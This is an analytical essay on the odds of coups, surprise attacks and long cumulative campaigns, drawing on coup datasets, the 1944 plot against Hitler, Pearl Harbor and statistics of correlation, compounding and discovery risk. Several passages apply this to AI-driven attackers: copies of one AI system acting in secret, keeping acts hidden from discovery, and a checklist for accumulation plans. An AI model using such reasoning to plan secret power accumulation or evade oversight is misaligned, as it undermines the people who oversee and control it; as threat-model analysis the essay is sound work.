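*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard count of coup attempts. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the August 1991 attempt by Soviet hardliners, who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. The original dataset lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

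Later versions have barely changed that figure. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares datasets, including a version to 2017 with 475 attempts and 235 successes, or 49%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) reports more than 490 attempts since 1950. If the total is about 495, the overall success rate is between 47% and 52%, no matter how many of the attempts after 2017 succeeded. Reclassifying older cases could move the rate further, and Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions when they added an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

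The success rate of coups peaked around 1970 and 1980, fell until the turn of the century and then rose, with 12 successes in 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010. The rise could easily be luck, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 18 tosses about 12% of the time, though plotters may also have become better at choosing their moment. NoonPost counts at least ten successes and seven failures in the wave of coups since 2020.

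The measured success rate of coups depends more on how coups and success are defined than on the dates covered. Rates range from 40% to 51% across the six datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compare. The rate is 48% in their own dataset, which covers only military coups and counts one as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days.

### The plots that nobody counts

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify arrests. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot, but nobody had tried to take power, and nobody can tell whether the officers would have. Leaving out such cases makes the data more reliable, but the 50% rate then applies only to plotters who recruited their allies, kept the secret and went ahead with the attempt.

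The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, records conspiracies as well as coups and attempts. Its list for 1945 to early 2026 has 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The lower figure is probably still too high, because some plotters gave up without being discovered. If two more conspiracies dissolved without trace for every one on the list, the rate per plot would be 27%. Nobody knows how many did, and conspiracies that governments invented make the rate look too low.

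Plotters also choose when to act, which makes even the success rate per attempt hard to interpret. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In a simple version of this argument, a plotter gains G from success and loses L from failure, so acting is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds L/(L + G), which is one half if G and L are equal. The observed success rate would then mostly reflect how much risk plotters accept. It would stay near one half even if governments became much harder to overthrow, because plotters would try less often. Attempts have indeed become much rarer since the 1960s without any clear fall in their success rate.

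An outsider judging a plan's chance of success therefore has to consider how far it has got. An estimate of 50% is much too high for people who have just begun to talk about a coup. It is a reasonable starting point once plotters who have waited years for a good opportunity have troops in the streets, though the outsider should then adjust it for who the plotters are.

### Joining the side that will win

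In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup, once it has begun, as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him defining this as a situation where everyone has an incentive to do what others are doing. Each officer's choice then depends on what he believes the other officers will do. Singh contrasts this with two older views, that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, and that it is a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

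Much of Singh's evidence comes from Ghana, where he interviewed officers who had fought for and against several coups. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined whoever seemed likely to win. This also explains why coups are seldom bloody. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause.

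A small change in one officer's willingness to join can decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose ten commanders are watching each other. The first will rebel whatever happens, the second will join once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten rebel. Now suppose the second commander wants to see two rebels before he moves. The first commander rebels alone and the coup collapses, although the officers' opinions are almost the same as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and another much like it does not.

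This is why plotters try to seize radio and television stations. A broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. According to Singh, plotters should use the broadcast to convince listeners that the coup has already won, rather than to air their grievances. The claim may become true if enough listeners believe it.

Singh found that the chance of success rises with the rank of the leaders. Albrecht and colleagues use a slightly different division, between "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership, and "combat officers", who do not. Elite officers succeeded in 76% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. Rank and political position usually go together, but not always. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954.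 The dataset classifies the first as a combat officers' coup and the second as an elite officers' coup, because by then Nasser sat on the ruling junta.

The gap between 76% and 29% suggests that much of a coup's chance of success is settled before it begins. A chief of staff can telephone the other generals, and his orders already imply that the army is behind him. A captain has to create that impression, so whether his coup works may depend on controlling a radio station. Operational details matter most in the plots that are least likely to succeed. But the gap does not prove Singh's theory, because senior officers also tend to have more troops and to know the government's weaknesses.

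The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is better evidence, since the two explanations predict different outcomes. The hardliners had the high command and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the hardliners in large numbers. The hardliners came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

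The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for Singh to explain. The rebels took over a major television station and broadcast that they had won, yet President Erdoğan spoke to the country by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can no longer decide the outcome when people have so many other sources of information. He also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that Singh's data start in 1950, which leaves out earlier coups where ideology clearly mattered. In February 1936, for example, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo while Japan's generals wavered. Once the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt, nobody important could support the rebels any longer.

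Orbach takes the Tokyo case as evidence against Singh, but it also fits the coordination theory fairly well. Once the emperor gave his order, each general knew what all the others would do. Whose orders had that effect depended on ideology, so an analyst needs to know the particular country as well as the general theory.

### The plot of 20 July 1944

Adolf Hitler had the same power over the German army's expectations, and this shaped the plot to kill him. The conspirators planned to use Valkyrie, an official scheme that allowed the Replacement Army, the forces stationed inside Germany, to suppress an uprising. They would kill Hitler, announce that a clique of party leaders was trying to seize power, and order the Replacement Army to arrest the leaders of the party and the SS. Most of the soldiers involved would not know that they were taking part in a coup.

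Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, the Replacement Army's chief of staff, carried the bomb. His post gave him access to Hitler, but the conspirators also needed him in Berlin to run the coup. The plan itself was weak here, because it put their most energetic leader out of action for hours at the critical moment. Stauffenberg had taken explosives to meetings with Hitler on 11 and 15 July without setting them off. On the 15th his allies in Berlin issued the first Valkyrie orders too early and had to pass them off as an exercise. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, neither day would count as a coup attempt.

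On 20 July 1944, Claus von Stauffenberg flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Someone interrupted him while he was preparing two explosive charges, and he took only one into the meeting. He put his briefcase under the table near Hitler and left the room. An officer then apparently pushed the briefcase behind a heavy table support. The meeting was in a wooden hut with open windows, which let much of the blast escape. The bomb went off at about 12:40 and killed four people, but Hitler survived with minor injuries.

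The interruption and the moved briefcase were accidents that mattered a great deal. Historians generally think both charges together would have killed everyone in the room. The plotters could not have predicted that an officer would move the briefcase to make room for his feet.

Stauffenberg saw the explosion, assumed that Hitler was dead, talked his way past the guards and flew to Berlin. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief signals officer, was supposed to cut off the headquarters' communications. But he discovered that Hitler was alive, and in any case he could block communications only partly and temporarily. In Berlin, General Friedrich Olbricht received an unclear report and waited, because he had sounded a false alarm five days earlier and a second would have exposed him. The main Valkyrie orders did not start going out until about 4 p.m., more than three hours after the explosion.

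The plan itself caused much of the delay. It required Hitler's death, but the conspirators in Berlin had no reliable way to confirm it and no good alternative if he survived. The plan also depended on General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Replacement Army, who knew something of the conspiracy but had never committed himself. Fromm telephoned headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to cooperate. The conspirators arrested him, but their orders then came from officers who had no authority to issue them.

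For a few hours the bluff partly worked. According to Orbach, while Hitler's fate was uncertain, many officers believed the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them. In Paris, troops under General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and the security service. But the conspirators never gained control of German radio, which announced that Hitler had survived. In Berlin they sent Major Otto Remer to seal off the government quarter, and he went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, whose telephone still worked. Goebbels put him through to Hitler, who told him to crush the revolt. By late evening, loyal officers had freed Fromm, who had Stauffenberg and three others shot that night. In Paris, Stülpnagel's men released their prisoners.

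The table leg and other accidents saved Hitler's life, but the coup also failed because the plan made everything else depend on his death and left nobody in Berlin ready to act without certain news of it. If Hitler had died, Remer could not have spoken to him by telephone, and the coup's chances would have been much better. Even then, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, would have had time to organise resistance during the idle hours in Berlin.

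### Surprise attacks and the wars that follow

Unlike coup plotters, leaders who launch a surprise attack on another country already have their army on their side, so they need only keep the enemy from preparing in time. They usually succeed. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Betts (1982) examines cases including the German offensives of 1940 and 1941, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli wars. In all of them the victim had warnings. Stalin, for example, had plenty of evidence that Germany would invade in June 1941 but thought he could prevent the attack by avoiding anything that looked provocative.

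*Strategic Surprise*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, goes further and says that every attempt at strategic surprise at the start of a twentieth-century war succeeded. This does not mean that such attempts are certain to succeed, because an attacker may call off the attack if the intended victim notices the preparations and mobilises, and then no war begins and nobody records a failure. Success here also means only that the victim was surprised, which is a much lower standard than winning.

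One explanation for the victims' failure is that war is rare. INSS cites Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, for this point, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose an attack comes once in 200 months, and a warning sign appears before 90% of attacks but also in 5% of quiet months. When the sign appears, the chance of an attack is only about 8%. A government that mobilised every time would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve, and it would soon stop listening to its analysts. The warning looks unmistakable in hindsight because everyone knows that an attack followed.

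The attackers in Betts's wars did much less well after their opening attacks. Germany defeated France within weeks in 1940, and Israel won the war of June 1967 in six days after destroying most of Egypt's air force on the first morning. But Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's on the United States ended in total defeat for the attackers, and the Korean War ended with the front line close to the original border. In 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel and then lost ground, though Egypt later recovered the Sinai by negotiation. Attackers won quickly where they could defeat the enemy's army before it recovered or help arrived.

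Military Strategy Magazine describes the Hamas raid on Israel of 7 October 2023 as a surprise that achieved its immediate goals and led to a war of attrition. It argues that surprise suspends the "dialectic" of war, the exchange of move and countermove, so that for a time the attacker can act almost as if there were no opponent. Once the victim recovers, the two sides' resources and willingness to fight matter again, and surprise has usually done little to change either in the attacker's favour.

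### Pearl Harbor and Kyiv

At Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Japan came close to a perfect first stroke. In about two hours its aircraft hit all eight battleships in the harbour and killed more than 2,400 people, while losing 29 planes. Within six months Japan had also taken the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

Yet the attack accomplished little that lasted. The American aircraft carriers were at sea, and six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. The bombers left the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base largely intact, and the base later supported the campaign that sank much of Japan's merchant shipping. The United States also commissioned more than a dozen new large carriers before the war ended, which Japan could not match. Sinking the carriers would have delayed the American advance, but American shipyards could still have built replacements.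 The attack also united a divided American public behind the war, which seriously hurt Japan's plan because it relied on the United States eventually accepting a negotiated peace.

Russia's attempt to take Kyiv in February 2022 failed much earlier. On the morning of 24 February, helicopters carried Russian airborne troops to Hostomel airport, on the edge of the city. Transport aircraft were to bring in reinforcements while armoured columns drove south from Belarus. Ukrainian troops counterattacked the same day. By the time a Russian ground column had secured the airport, the runway was unusable. The columns on the roads north of Kyiv stalled under fire and ran short of supplies.

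Russia's planners also seem to have assumed that Ukraine's government would flee or lose control. Instead, President Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself with his colleagues in central Kyiv on the evening of 25 February. Singh's problem arose here too, since the video showed officials and soldiers across the country that the government was still there and that others would fight. The United States had warned publicly of an invasion for weeks, so the attack was at best a partial surprise. By early April Russia had withdrawn from the whole Kyiv region.

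Like Germany in 1914, Russia still had its army after the plan failed, and it held a large area in the south and east. The war became one of attrition, and more than three years later the two armies were still fighting.

### Madagascar in 2025 and Niger in 2026

Two recent attempts to seize power show how little can be decided on the first day. In October 2025 CAPSAT, an elite army unit, ousted Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* counts this as the country's second successful coup in five attempts. Weeks of protests over power and water cuts had already weakened the government. CAPSAT sided with the protesters, Rajoelina left the country, and the unit's Colonel Michael Randrianirina took the oath as president on 17 October.

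A colonel's success looks unusual given the low success rate of coups by officers outside the political elite. But CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so other soldiers had good reason to think that its choice would be decisive again. The coup put the plotters' leader in office, which is what plotters most directly want. But control of the presidency does not provide the money or engineers needed to repair the power and water supply.

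Soldiers in Niger attempted a coup on 29 August 2026 and failed. They fought forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, for several hours in the capital, Niamey. The defence ministry then said that its forces had regained control. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the attempt the most serious challenge to the regime since it took power in 2023. The attackers did not hold power for even a day, but the attempt revealed that part of the army was willing to fight the government.

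Tchiani's 2023 seizure of power in Niger easily passed the seven-day test, but three years later he faced a coup attempt from within the armed forces. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, coups rarely bring the gains their leaders promise and tend to lead to more coups. allAfrica (2026) also questions whether a coup is the best remedy for a country's economic and political problems. The 50% base rate is therefore a poor guide for a plan that needs lasting control, which is much harder to achieve than passing the seven-day test.

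### When the attacker is much stronger

Most of these attackers were no stronger than the people they attacked. Coup plotters are usually a fraction of the army, and Japan had a far smaller economy than the United States. Their success rates may not apply to an attacker with an overwhelming advantage. Such an attacker might recover from failures that ruined weaker ones, or wait until the odds were far better than even.

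Clausewitz thought little of strategic surprise, but the strategist Colin Gray notes that advances in technology have seemed to make a decisive attack without warning much more feasible. The record of new weapons is less encouraging for attackers. War on the Rocks gives the example of Japan's Zero fighter, which dominated the air for about a year until the Allies developed better tactics and aircraft. It makes an exception only for nuclear weapons, which it credits with ending the Second World War. Their effect is hard to isolate, however, because Japan's economy was already near collapse and the Soviet Union entered the war in the same week.

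First strokes have often succeeded because the attacker had far more ordinary military power. The United States overthrew Manuel Noriega in Panama within weeks in 1989–90, and an opposition that had won an election was ready to govern. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting an insurgency. Greater strength improved the odds of seizing the capital in both countries, but it did not ensure that people would obey the government that followed.

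The coup data suggest that the kind of advantage matters too. Plotters inside the leadership do far better than plotters who only command troops, and the Soviet hardliners lost even though they had most of the force on their side. More firepower would not have helped them much, but being better at predicting or shaping what others believed might have. Some AI scenarios assume an attacker that needs no human soldiers and so avoids the problem of recruiting them. There is no historical base rate for such an attacker. It would still face defenders who could coordinate against it, unless its first stroke also removed their ability to do so.

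## Estimating the odds of accumulation

A coup usually fails if one essential step fails, but a cumulative strategy can succeed even when most of its actions fail. Suppose someone makes a thousand independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, and needs at least 250 to succeed. On average, 300 will. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. Since 250 is about three and a half standard deviations below the average, the plan has a better than 99.9% chance of success. A plan that needs all ten of its steps to succeed, each with the same 30% chance, would work about six times in a million.

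The estimate doesn't depend on knowing which of the thousand attempts will succeed, and the odds can differ between attempts. If half the attempts have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, the average is still 300 successes and the standard deviation falls slightly, to 13. The number of attempts matters more. With a hundred attempts at 30% each, the chance of reaching a threshold of 25 successes is about 89%, because luck evens out less over fewer attempts.

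### A wrong average or a wrong threshold

If the true success rate is 24% instead of 30%, the chance of reaching 250 successes falls to about a quarter. An error of six percentage points would barely change anyone's view of a single attempt, and it is hard to detect in advance. A trial of a hundred attempts with a true rate of 24% produces 30 or more successes about one time in ten. The error matters more as the plan grows. With ten thousand attempts and a threshold of 2,500, a 24% rate gives only a 1% chance of success, because with more attempts the share that succeeds is more likely to be close to 24%, below the 25% needed.

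Misjudging the threshold causes similar errors. With a thousand attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, the plan has a 92% chance of working if the threshold is 280 successes, about 50% if it is 300, and 9% if it is 320. Wylie thought nobody knows the threshold beforehand. An analyst who believes it is equally likely to be anywhere between 200 and 400 should put the plan's chances at about 50%, however well he knows the success rate.

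The opponent can also repair the damage. Suppose the attempts bring an average of 15 gains a month. Without repairs, the total reaches 250 in about 17 months. If the opponent reverses three gains a month, this takes about 21 months, and if the opponent reverses 15, the total stops growing.

Repair often speeds up as damage mounts, because there is more to fix and more reason to fix it. If the attacker adds g damage each month and the opponent repairs a fixed share r of the outstanding damage, the total levels off at g/r. With 15 gains a month and 10% repaired, it settles at 150 and never gets near 250. With 5% repaired, it would level off at 300, and it passes 250 after about three years. Both cases begin with nearly the same rise, so early success is weak evidence that a campaign will reach its threshold.

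### Shared causes of failure

The first calculation also assumed that the attempts were independent. Correlation measures departures from independence. It is 0 if one attempt's result is unrelated to another's and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If the correlation between every pair of attempts is 0.05, an attempt has a 33.5% chance of success when a given other attempt succeeded and a 28.5% chance when that one failed.

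Across a thousand attempts, however, the effect is large. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Here that factor is about 51, so the standard deviation rises from 14.5 to 103. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 250 drops from near certainty to about 69%. A planner who wanted a 95% chance would have to lower the threshold to about 130. The thousand attempts now protect against bad luck only about as well as 20 independent ones would. Making ten thousand attempts against a threshold of 2,500 leaves the chance at about 69%, because the shared influence affects the extra attempts too.

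The odds depend heavily on how widely the attempts share a cause. If the same correlation of 0.05 exists only within separate groups of ten, the chance of reaching 250 is still 99.8%. Similarly, Pivato (2017) proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that, under a suitable voting rule, a large electorate converges on the correct answer despite correlation among voters, provided that the average covariance between them becomes small as the electorate grows. In a submarine campaign, a torpedo defect shared by every boat reduces the whole fleet's results, while the effects of bad weather in one strait average out across the ocean.

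Shared causes can also help a weak plan. A thousand independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, have almost no chance of reaching a threshold of 350 successes. A correlation of 0.05 between the attempts raises that chance to about 32%, because they may all benefit from the same piece of luck. An analyst who finds a common cause should therefore check whether the threshold is above or below the expected total before adjusting the estimate up or down.

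Before the financial crisis of 2008, investors made expensive mistakes about both averages and correlations. Banks pooled loans and sold claims on each pool, ranked by priority, so that the safest claims lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the principle with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. If a claim loses money only when both bonds default, its chance of loss is 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if the bonds always default together.

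Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, took the middle-priority claims on each pool, and pooled those claims again. The bonds had a 5% default rate and a correlation of 0.20 within each pool. On those assumptions, the middle-priority claim on the second pool earned the top rating, AAA. Raising the correlation to 0.60 cut its expected payoff by a quarter, and raising the default rate to 10% cut it by half. The top-priority claims on the original pools had a wider margin for error. They lost nothing until a pool had lost 12% of its value, so doubling the default rate cut their expected payoff by only about 0.01%.

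Correlations well above 0.05 are common when the same kind of mind makes all the judgments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three AI models from different companies, all of the GPT-4o generation, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, the average of three forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is therefore fair only if the human figures include that effect too.

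*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. These experiments measured answers to questions, and actions in the world may be less correlated or more. Still, treating a thousand actions by copies of one AI system as a thousand independent attempts is a strong assumption.

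### When gains produce further gains

In the sums above, a gain was worth the same whenever it came. But money can earn interest, and a company can spend this year's revenue on next year's growth. If two rivals grow at constant rates a and b, the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by exp((a − b)t) over time t, so two rivals that both grow at 50% a year stay in the same proportion.

To go from 1% of the combined total to half of it, a rival has to raise the ratio from 1:99 to 1:1. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the rival's annual growth advantage. An advantage of 10 percentage points a year takes 46 years, and an advantage of 100 points takes 4.6. These are continuous rates, so a 100-point advantage multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 each year. The smaller rival needs more than half of that time to reach even a tenth of the total, so an opponent who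 starts to worry at that point has less than half of it left.

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI are a recent real case with a gap of about 100 points. The research group Epoch AI fitted growth of about 10 times a year to Anthropic's annualised revenue and 3.4 times a year to OpenAI's, and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. It gave a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027 and warned that growth this fast often slows. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI was at a little over $40 billion in August. The companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

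The projection of the overtaking was about right, but the growth rates did not stay constant. Axios reported in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times that of a year earlier. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualised revenue ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months before. A forecast that compares two compounding quantities depends on the gap between their growth rates, and an error in that gap compounds too.

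Growth rates may also rise with size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines economies that follow Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. Output rises faster and faster under this equation and would become infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so the equation can describe only a limited period. If two economies follow it with the same k and one starts out twice as large, the ratio of their outputs grows to 3:1 halfway to the larger one's infinite point and 11:1 nine-tenths of the way there.

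One objection to this argument is that countries that trade grow partly as one economy, so a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest if the other countries traded with each other. Forethought thinks the argument survives because a country or trading bloc could start with more than half. It finds a different objection fairly convincing, which is that lagging countries can copy technology the leader had to invent, narrowing the gap between a and b. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader would have to make a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. A lead therefore compounds only if the leader keeps most of what the lead produces.

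### Early luck and large stakes

When gains simply add up, early luck matters less as the total grows. Ten extra successes at the start are still worth ten when the total reaches 300. In a compounding process, they grow with the total. If a rival with 20 units gains ten more by luck, it will be 50% larger at every later date than it would otherwise have been, provided its growth rate stays the same. The same ten units would add only 1% to a rival that already had a thousand.

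The effects of luck last even longer when success improves the odds of further success. For example, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. The average share over many urns is predictable, but history happens only once, so it resembles a single urn, whose final share is unpredictable.

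Research grants seem to work partly like this. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes a study in which applicants just above the cut-off in one competition later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Winners had more resources for further applications, and losers tended to stop applying. In studies of academic careers generally, though, observational data have repeatedly suggested that lasting differences in success come from differences between people, while field experiments support self-reinforcing luck. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) argues that reinforcement can produce data that look like differences in ability. A long record of gains is therefore not enough to show whether a rival has a real growth advantage.

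Biologists can run the same competition many times, which historians cannot. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025) reports that in a six-month contest among wild yeast strains, the strains' initial growth advantage strongly predicted which would last. In one environment, the same strain was the only finalist in all 20 repeats. In three others, three to five strains reached the end in varying proportions. A large enough advantage seems to outweigh early luck, but luck still affects the result when the leading competitors are closely matched.

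Compounding also makes the size of each bet important. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin. They told the players it would land heads 60% of the time, and capped winnings at $250. In simulations, a player who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% lost almost everything. Eighteen players bet all their money on a single flip.

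Large bets do harm because a loss takes away money that later bets need. If a player stakes a fraction f of his money each time, the money's typical growth per flip is 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f). This growth peaks at about 2% when f = 20%, and is slightly negative when f = 40%, even though each bet still has a favourable average return. A player who stakes everything each time faces a chain in which he must win every flip, so his chance of surviving ten flips is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. A plan with a good average gain can therefore still be likely to fail if single setbacks are large compared with what the planner has left.

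### Discovery risk

The discovery of a secret effort can be a setback of that size. If one exposure ends the effort, secret accumulation becomes a chain in which every act must stay hidden. With a discovery risk of q per act, the chance of remaining hidden after n acts is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a thousand acts, that chance is 37% if the risk per act is 0.1%, and less than 1% if the risk is 0.5%. A 90% chance of keeping a thousand acts hidden would require a risk per act of about one in 9,500.

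Success no longer looks almost certain once the risk of discovery is included. The planner who needs 250 successes at 30% each has to make about 833 attempts on average. If each attempt has a 0.1% risk of discovery, the chance that all of them stay hidden is only about 43%. Failed attempts, which were harmless in the original calculation, now add to the risk of discovery.

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied similar reasoning to people instead of acts. If N people keep a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in any year, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

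1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p, the yearly leak rate per person, from three secrets that came out: an American internet surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year, and the highest was 60 times greater. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep it for ten. At the highest rate, about 42 people could keep it for five years with the same risk.

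These numbers are rough, with errors in both directions. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which probably makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. But he also assumed that everyone in an agency knew the secret, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which makes each person seem more discreet. He left out discovery by outsiders. The formula also understates the danger for very large groups, because even if a leak were certain every year, the formula would give the secret a 37% chance of lasting a year. In one version of the 2016 model, the probability that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), corrects this by adding up the risk over time.

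Discovery also has to lead to action. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. If an act has a 0.1% chance of being discovered and the opponent responds effectively only half the time, each act has a 0.05% chance of being stopped, and a series of a thousand acts has a 61% chance of never being stopped. An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of discovery and the chance of an effective response separately.

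If exposure only sets the effort back, the expected loss should be subtracted from the average gain per act. Suppose each act has a 0.5% chance of exposure, and each exposure wipes out 20 earlier gains. Over a thousand acts, exposure would wipe out about 100 gains, reducing the expected total from 300 to 200, well short of the threshold. An open effort such as a blockade doesn't carry this risk, but its opponent can start responding on the first day.

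### A checklist for cumulative plans

A plan with steady gains should, on average, gain faster than the opponent replaces its losses, by enough to exceed the threshold in the time available. Correlation determines how much margin the plan needs, and the consequences of exposure affect whether it will have that time. If gains compound, the analyst should compare the two sides' growth rates instead of subtracting one total from the other.

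| Quantity | What to find out | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | The success rate over many comparable attempts, including failures | Relying on a short or lucky record |
| Opponent's replacement rate | How fast the opponent repairs losses now, and how fast he could if alarmed | Treating the current rate as fixed |
| Threshold | What the opponent can no longer do once the total reaches it | Choosing one figure and ignoring the range |
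| Correlation | Which tools, people, information or defences affect many attempts at once | Counting attempts instead of independent attempts |
| Cost of exposure | Whether discovery costs one gain, many gains or the whole effort | Leaving failed attempts out of the risk |

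## What long campaigns of small gains show

American submarines failed to sink nearly three-quarters of the Japanese merchant ships they attacked in the Second World War, yet they did more than any other force to destroy Japan's merchant fleet. German submarine attacks on British shipping failed to defeat Britain in either world war, although the Germans sank far more tonnage in their best months than the Americans did in theirs. The results differed mostly because Japan and Britain responded differently.

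### The American campaign in numbers

The U.S. Naval Institute counts 51 American submarines in the Pacific at the time of Pearl Harbor, 12 of them dating from around the First World War. Only about a third could be on patrol at once, across eight million square miles of ocean. HistoryNet gives approximate results for each year, but no patrol or tonnage totals for 1945. Tonnage here measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight.

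| Period | Patrols | Merchant ships sunk | Tons sunk | Ships per patrol | Submarines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 to end of 1942 | 350 | 180 | 725,000 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 1943 | 350 | 335 | 1.5 million | 1.0 | 15 |
| 1944 | 520 | 603 | 2.7 million | 1.2 | 19 |
| 1945 | – | 156 | – | – | 8 |

These yearly counts add up to 1,274 ships, more than the official total of 1,113, so they show the trend more reliably than the exact total. Success was also uneven, as 84 of the 263 American submarines counted by the history website Unrestricted never sank a merchant ship.

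American submarines sank 4.8 million of the 8.6 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan lost from all causes, or 55%. These figures come from the official tables in ibiblio's *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, which cover ships of 500 tons or more. The often-quoted figure of 60% is the submarines' share of the tonnage sunk by American forces, which leaves out accidents and sinkings by other Allies. By number of ships, the submarines' share of all losses was only 47%, because the ships they sank were larger than average.

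Submarines sank a little under half of all the shipping Japan had during the war, counting the roughly 6 million tons it started with, the 0.8 million it captured and the 3.2 million it built. None of the percentages above is a share of this total. *The Whipsaw at Work* (Eno, 2018) puts the submarines' share at 90% of 10 million tons by 1944, nearly twice what the official tables support.

The submarine force lost 52 boats, about 18% of those that saw combat duty, and 3,505 men, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Of the roughly 16,000 men who went on patrol, 22% died, according to HistoryNet. But the loss of one boat rarely endangered the others, and American yards built new ones much faster than Japan sank them.

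### Twenty-one months of bad torpedoes

The standard American submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, had three faults. It ran about ten feet too deep and often passed under its target. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set it off beneath a ship's hull, went off early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit squarely, so a well-aimed shot was the most likely to fail.

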